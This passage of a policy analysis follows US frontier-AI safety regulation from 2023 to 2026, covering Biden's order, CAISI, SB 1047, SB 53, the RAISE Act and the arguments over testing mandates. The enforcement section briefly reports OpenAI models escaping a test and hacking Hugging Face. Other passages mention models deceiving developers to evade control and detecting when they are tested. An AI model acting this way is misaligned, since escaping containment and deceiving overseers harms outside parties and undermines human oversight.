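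In September 2024 Commerce acknowledged that the American threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 among the first models to pass it, but Grok 3 was released in February 2025, after the order had ended. The developer of ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, reported using about 10^24 operations, ten times the order's threshold for biological models. For general-purpose models, the order's main practical effect was to make companies disclose what they planned to train next.

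The argument for such a threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training begins, and that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute as a way to pre-select models for closer attention, including capability tests. A threshold used this way can be approximate. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute, so more dangerous models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. A threshold can also miss models that improve mainly by "thinking" longer when they answer a question, since that computation happens after training. The order allowed for these changes by directing Commerce to update the definition regularly.

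### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent to selected companies on 26 January 2024. In September its export bureau, BIS, proposed a permanent rule. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and compliance to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total (Federal Register, 2024).

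The BIS proposal would have required a company to report by email every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, including about red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A multiplication followed by an addition would have counted as two operations, which would have prevented a company from halving its total by counting the pair as one.

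BIS had to justify these requirements as a way to collect information about defence supply. It argued that weapons makers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. This reasoning was plausible, but a safety law would not have needed a defence justification.

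Developers hardly opposed the rule. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made the main objection on principle, arguing that an emergency statute should not support a permanent peacetime programme. Bullock thought the rule required little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months, and expected it to survive unless the next administration dropped it.

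Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the executive order the proposal was based on. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the proposal.

### The AI Safety Institute

The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute within days of the order and placed it inside NIST. The institute, CAISI's predecessor, was meant to develop ways of testing advanced models and to run tests itself. Because no statute had created it, a later administration could rename it or change its mission without asking Congress.

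On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Later that year it tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first time federal staff had examined frontier models before their release. The executive order had never required such testing. The companies had agreed to it voluntarily and could release a model whatever the institute found. Because the agreements did not rely on the Defense Production Act, they did not end when the order was revoked.

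### Why Congress passed nothing

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI with executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024, a year after Altman's testimony, Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI research. They asked Senate committees to work out whether and when the law should require an evaluation before release, but had not begun to write such a requirement themselves.

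The bill that got furthest came from John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024. It classified AI systems by use, much as IBM had recommended. For the riskiest uses, such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have tested their systems against federal standards and certified the results themselves, as car makers do. A frontier model would not have been covered simply because it was powerful. At the same meeting, the committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. Neither bill reached a full Senate vote, and both lapsed in January 2025.

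In April 2024 the Republican senator Mitt Romney and his colleagues Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a plan much closer to Altman's licence. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have notified the government before training such a model and obtained a licence before releasing it. The licence could come in tiers, so that a riskier model might go only to vetted customers. The group introduced a bill in December 2024, days before that Congress ended. The bill lapsed too, and Romney retired from the Senate.

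The senators disagreed about what to regulate. Thune and Klobuchar focused on how people use AI, while Romney's group focused on what a model can do. A bill written on one basis does little for someone worried about the other, and no AI disaster had forced them to choose. In John Kingdon's terms, the problem was contested and the solution was unfinished, since nobody could yet say which test results should keep a model off the market. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which made it harder for Republicans to support anything resembling it. The pledges and the order may also have reduced the pressure to legislate by making it look as though someone was already dealing with the issue.

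### California's SB 1047

The first full public argument over developers' safety duties took place in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and some modified versions of them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that the duties began before training. The bill required a developer to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

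This was a testing mandate with a pass standard. The developer would first decide whether it had met the standard, and a court would review that decision later. The mandate went further than anything the federal government had adopted.

Supporters argued that the bill mostly turned existing promises into law. The large developers had already pledged to test for these dangers, but they faced no penalty for breaking their pledges. Supporters also argued that pressure from customers would not make companies careful enough, because customers would seldom be the victims. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did Elon Musk.

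OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in California's congressional delegation, including Nancy Pelosi. Many opponents worried about its effect on models with public weights, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer might be blamed for what a stranger did with its model. Wiener's amendments reduced this risk, for instance by dropping the shutdown duty for copies outside the developer's control, but could not remove it. If a released model could help build a weapon once someone had stripped out its safeguards, the developer had created part of that danger, and the bill was meant to make developers consider it before release. That might well have discouraged some releases, and the two sides disagreed about whether this was a drawback or the bill's purpose.

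OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models should be federal, because they concern national security and because 50 sets of state rules would slow companies down. Its argument was weakened by the fact that Congress was not close to passing any. Anthropic objected to an early version of the bill that let the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and to a proposed new state agency. In August Wiener dropped the agency and largely limited fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

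The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. Both are fair criticisms of a compute threshold, although the first supports a broader law and the second a narrower one. But the first is a weak reason to leave the largest models without any rule. Newsom said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts to advise on safeguards. A year later he signed a law that required large developers to publish their safety plans but did not include SB 1047's ban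 on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

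## 2025: the order is revoked and the case against a mandate becomes policy

President Trump ended the federal reporting duty on his first day in office, and within six months his administration had adopted the main arguments against a testing mandate as official policy. The government continued to test frontier models, but only with the developers' consent. Several of the arguments are strong objections to licensing but much weaker objections to a rule that only requires developers to give government testers access to their models.

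### The reversal

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other Biden orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The section explaining the revocations mentions diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

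Vice President JD Vance explained the thinking behind the policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025), but added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

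On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Its new jobs were to assess foreign models and guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That was largely right about the testing, but the examples of demonstrable risks did not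 include a model escaping human control, which Biden's order had named.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. In it, officials wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". But they also thought the most powerful models might soon pose new national security risks, and told CAISI to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers (*2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had defended Biden's reporting rule, listed this passage first among the plan's good points in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

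The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI's findings could eventually prompt regulation. The administration did not oppose compulsory safety checks in principle. The same plan would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It proposed no similar requirement for AI developers. By December 2025, Trump was also trying to limit state AI laws through an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

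### Losing ground to China

The most influential objection in Washington is that a testing law would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. The White House plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in which the winner sets the world's standards and gains economic and military advantages. If the American lead is a few months, a review of that length could erase it. The law might also improve safety only slightly, because anyone refused an American model could download a Chinese one that is nearly as capable.

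The American lead over Chinese models is short, but estimates of its length differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in May 2026, to be about eight months behind. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

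The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller in percentages than in months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily put it at around 3 percent in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are consistent with the estimates in months, because when both countries' models score close to the maximum on a test, a few points can separate models released half a year apart.

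The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later British and American government testers found it far behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The American lead was therefore larger in at least one of the abilities a mandate would test, and a downloadable Chinese model was not yet a full substitute for a dangerous American one.

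Supporters of a mandate reply that testing before release would not slow training. A developer could keep working on its next model, use the finished one internally and supply the military while testers examined it. The American lead also rests on advantages that a short review would not affect. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web. To the extent that Chinese developers learn by distilling American models, a later American release delays them too.

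The White House's own plan contains another reply. According to the plan, because America leads, the dangers found in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. That is a reason to test American models early and thoroughly, and it applies whether or not the developer agrees.

### What China requires before launch

On paper, China already has a stricter rule than most American bills propose. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers most chatbots. The company tests its own model and applies to the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The local office can run further tests before passing the application to the national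 office. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard published in February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Other groups cover discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of personal rights.

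This is mainly a system of political censorship, and few Americans would want to copy it. It reveals little about whether a model can help build a weapon. Testing for other dangers seems to depend more on companies' willingness to take part. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated the safety of 15 models from three developers and placed nine at medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. However, the institute has kept most of its detailed results anonymous.

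Chinese developers narrowed the gap even though they needed compulsory approval before launch. That doesn't prove approval is harmless, since they might have moved faster without it. The rules also exempt research, internal use and services offered only abroad, so a company can publish a model's weights for foreign users while its domestic service awaits approval. But Chinese companies do face a hurdle before launch, contrary to the common claim that only their American rivals would.

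### Delay and cost

Vance promised in Paris not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students", and cited the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, as a warning. Vance said that small firms faced endless legal costs under it and that some had blocked European users. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, provides good evidence for this. It found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that new apps arrived at half the previous rate.

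The GDPR, however, applies to almost any business that handles personal data, whereas a mandate for frontier models would apply to a handful of companies. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each. If compulsory testing took ten times as long, at $200 an hour, each company would pay around $670,000 a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047. This estimate leaves out the computing power used for testing and any sales lost while waiting, and the lost sales would probably be the larger cost.

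Costs become serious for small firms if the threshold is low. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance and checking under the EU's AI Act, which regulates some AI systems according to their use, would add roughly €9,000 to €14,500, or 5 to 9 percent, to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000.

How much a delay matters depends on how often companies release models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The average interval was 63 days. The table shows what would have happened if OpenAI had finished each model on its actual release date and a review had begun only then.

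| Model | Actual release | After a 30-day review | After a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 11 March 2026 |

A 30-day review would have taken up nearly half the average interval between releases, and GPT-5.1 would have reached the public a day after OpenAI finished its successor. A 90-day review would have been longer than the interval, so OpenAI would often have had two models waiting at once and might have dropped the older one. The delay would not have grown from one model to the next, however, and the pace of development would have stayed the same.

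A 30-day wait equals about 14 percent of a seven-month lead over China, and a 90-day wait about 42 percent. If the lead is only four months, the shares rise to about 25 and 74 percent. A 90-day wait for every model would therefore be a real concession to competitors. A 30-day wait would be a fairly modest one, and smaller still if it overlapped with the company's own testing.

Government testers can do at least an initial evaluation within that time. They published preliminary results on Kimi K3, covering only some of the usual tests, seven days after its release. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the month it came out. Reviewing several American models at once, with time to examine their safeguards, would require more staff.

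Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because safeguards on published weights are easy to remove. A pass standard that relied on safeguards could therefore keep capable open models off the market, and users might turn to Chinese ones. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. The White House wants leading open models to be American, partly because universities and start-ups depend on them.

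But a missed danger is also hardest to correct in an open-weight model. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A mandate would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, but the required tests could have revealed the danger to officials if an American company had built a similarly capable model first. That was likely, because the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

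### Capture by large developers

Vance suspected that the companies asking for regulation wanted protection from competitors. He told the Paris summit that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the public benefits or the incumbent does (Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). A large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one can. It also knows more about the technology than the regulator does, so it can steer the rules towards tests its own models already pass.

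OpenAI's 2023 request for a licensing agency fits this suspicion, but its later opposition to SB 1047, which Google and Meta shared, fits less well. Companies that expected a binding rule to protect them would presumably have supported one when it was proposed. The companies may have liked the idea of regulation more than any actual bill, or wanted a federal rule they could help write.

A high threshold would protect small firms from compliance costs, but not from tests designed around the leading companies' products. Having government staff write and run the tests would help. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can go wrong when a regulator leaves much of that work to the manufacturer. The voluntary system has a similar weakness, because testers who might lose their access have a reason to avoid offending the company, and a legal right of access would remove that reason.

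### Political misuse

An official who can hold back a product worth billions of dollars can ask for favours that have nothing to do with safety. Lutnick and Vance both associated AI safety rules with censorship, and their own administration has given reason for the worry. The White House called in its Action Plan for the government to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. These instructions affect government purchases and voluntary guidance, but if the same officials decided which models could be sold, they could impose their views on everyone's chatbot, as China's regulator does.

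Political interference can also affect ordinary product regulation. In December 2011 the Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In April 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the FDA to allow the sales. That correction took 16 months, far longer than the commercial life of most AI models.

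Officials can have this kind of power even without a testing law, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed. In a testing law, Congress could limit the grounds for blocking a model to a short list of severe harms, require written reasons and give companies an appeal within days. Those limits would restrain an official who cares about losing in court, but they would do less to restrain one who only needs to delay a release by a few weeks. The objection therefore remains a serious one to any power to block models.

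### No agreed standard to test against

Setting a pass mark requires evaluators to agree on what to measure, and they don't. The White House conceded in the Action Plan that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and asked federal science agencies to help develop the science of evaluation. Even comparisons of general ability can be disputed. The Decoder reported that when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an independent index showed it roughly constant. A company refused permission to release a model because of one test could probably find another that favoured it.

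Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Legislators setting a pass standard would have to decide whether one success in ten is too many and how to allow for the missing defenders. Problems with the tests, such as models detecting that they are being tested, would make any standard even harder to defend.

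But Congress has not always waited for settled tests. The 1938 drug law required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" and left officials to decide what that meant as the science improved. The K3 evaluation was also useful without a pass mark, because officials learned from it roughly how the model compared with others and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Poor standards are therefore a good reason not to give test scores automatic legal effect, but a weak reason not to collect them, especially since testers need access to new models to improve their methods.

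### Liability and existing law

Some opponents think courts and existing regulators can deal with harmful AI without any check before release. The free-market think tank R Street praised Vance's speech for its "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies by default and answer for any harm afterwards (*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. One advantage of liability is that it lets developers, who usually know more about their products than an agency does, choose the cheapest way to make them safe. Fraud, discrimination and negligence are also illegal whether or not they involve AI.

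In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and that it saves the cost of supervising firms that never cause harm. It works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

If a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would cost far less than the harm it was expected to prevent, but more than the company itself expected to lose. Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference to a crime someone else committed, which may be impossible if the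 attacker is unknown or abroad.

Existing law may well be enough for everyday harms such as bad financial advice, but it is poorly suited to the catastrophes that most testing proposals address. The administration also weakened its own argument by telling the Federal Trade Commission to review past cases for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", because relying on existing law instead of a mandate requires agencies that are willing to enforce it.

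### Free speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Free-speech groups such as the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argue that existing First Amendment protections apply to AI. If software is speech, a law that requires a licence to publish it resembles a prior restraint on books.

Courts have partly accepted this for ordinary code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules requiring a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000)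 that source code is protected speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can't read them. A model's answers are easier to defend, because users have a right to receive information, but the law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A general power to refuse approval would be much more likely to be struck down than a narrow law on cyber and biological weapons. The narrow law would have a reasonable chance of surviving, particularly if it followed *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly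 and go promptly to court.

### How the objections change without a veto

Some of these objections would be much weaker if the law only required developers to give testers access. In the table, compulsory testing means that developers must give testers access for a fixed period before release.

| Objection | Licensing | Compulsory testing without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| China | A slow agency could use up the American lead | The loss can't exceed the fixed period |
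| Delay and cost | The wait may have no limit | Staff time and a short wait remain |
| Capture | Large firms could help keep rivals out | They could still influence the tests |
| Political misuse | Officials could refuse approval | They could leak or exploit results |
| Lack of standards | Officials need a defensible pass mark | They need none |
| Existing law is enough | Applies in full | Applies in full, though results could help courts |
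| Free speech | A refusal may be a prior restraint | Only the waiting period raises that problem |

The lack of standards, the free-speech problem and the fear of an endless wait are therefore mainly objections to licensing. Compulsory access raises one legal question of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest records before they face a penalty for refusing. A testing law would probably have to give developers a similar chance.

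Opponents doubt that officials given access without a veto would leave release decisions to developers. They argue that officials who learn a model is dangerous will want to stop it, and could threaten to use export controls or cancel government contracts. Many supporters have the opposite concern, that a developer could ignore an alarming result.

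## 2025–2026: state safety laws and the attempts to override them

State legislatures have passed the only binding American safety laws written for frontier models. The White House and some of the largest technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws, which would require a new federal law. This gives supporters of a federal testing mandate something to trade, since companies that would otherwise oppose a mandate might accept one in return for relief from state laws. But the first override Congress considered, in 2025, included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

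### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. To comply with budget reconciliation rules, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, made the pause a condition of funding instead. Under its 5 June text, states would have had to pause enforcement for ten years to qualify for $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

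Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Republicans in Congress who broke with their party argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread, The Markup (2025) reported. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the budget bill if the moratorium stayed in it.

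Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most influential Republican in the dispute, feared that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on children's safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, as Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Within about a day, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

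The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, and a day earlier a five-year version had looked likely to pass. Blackburn did not oppose all preemption either. A bill she drafted in March 2026 would override state AI laws where they conflicted with its protections, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The vote is better evidence that senators would not suspend state laws without getting something in return. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill later in 2025, also failed.

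### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version, which closely resembles California's law, on 27 March 2026.

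| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
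| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Testing before release | Not required | Not required |
| State power to block an unsafe model | None | None |

Both states use President Biden's 2023 compute threshold but also count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading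 control.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. California also protects employees who report serious dangers. Smaller companies that train models above the compute threshold have some of these duties, including incident reporting, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

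Neither law requires a particular test. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside evaluators, but the company chooses the methods and the limits. If it promises to test every model for biological risks before release, that promise becomes enforceable, which gives the company a reason to keep the framework vague. The company can also change the promise, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can publish the summary of results on the day of release, so officials get no time to examine the model first.

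Under the final text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This rule resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the regulator does not assess whether the model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. A new office in the state's financial regulator may add reporting and publication requirements, which could make the law more demanding without new legislation.

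An early version of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's records, was closer to a testing mandate and required developers to describe in detail the tests of whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that California's legislators likewise weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies.

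A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue. Bad publicity probably deters the biggest developers more than the fine. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

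### Enforcement so far

The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the group could not sue OpenAI under SB 53.

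In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions leave room for such a gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with very high thresholds. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

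In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Outsiders still cannot judge how well incident reporting works, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027.

States have used their ordinary consumer laws more aggressively. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They also allege that the company rushed its safety testing. Such a case can punish a company for misleading customers about its tests, but only after it has released the product.

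### The order of December 2025

After Congress twice failed to suspend state AI laws, President Trump tried to weaken them through the executive branch. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

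The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". It directed Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress, but their draft could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres (except for general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. The order left room for further exemptions but did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk.

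None of this suspended any state law, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained.

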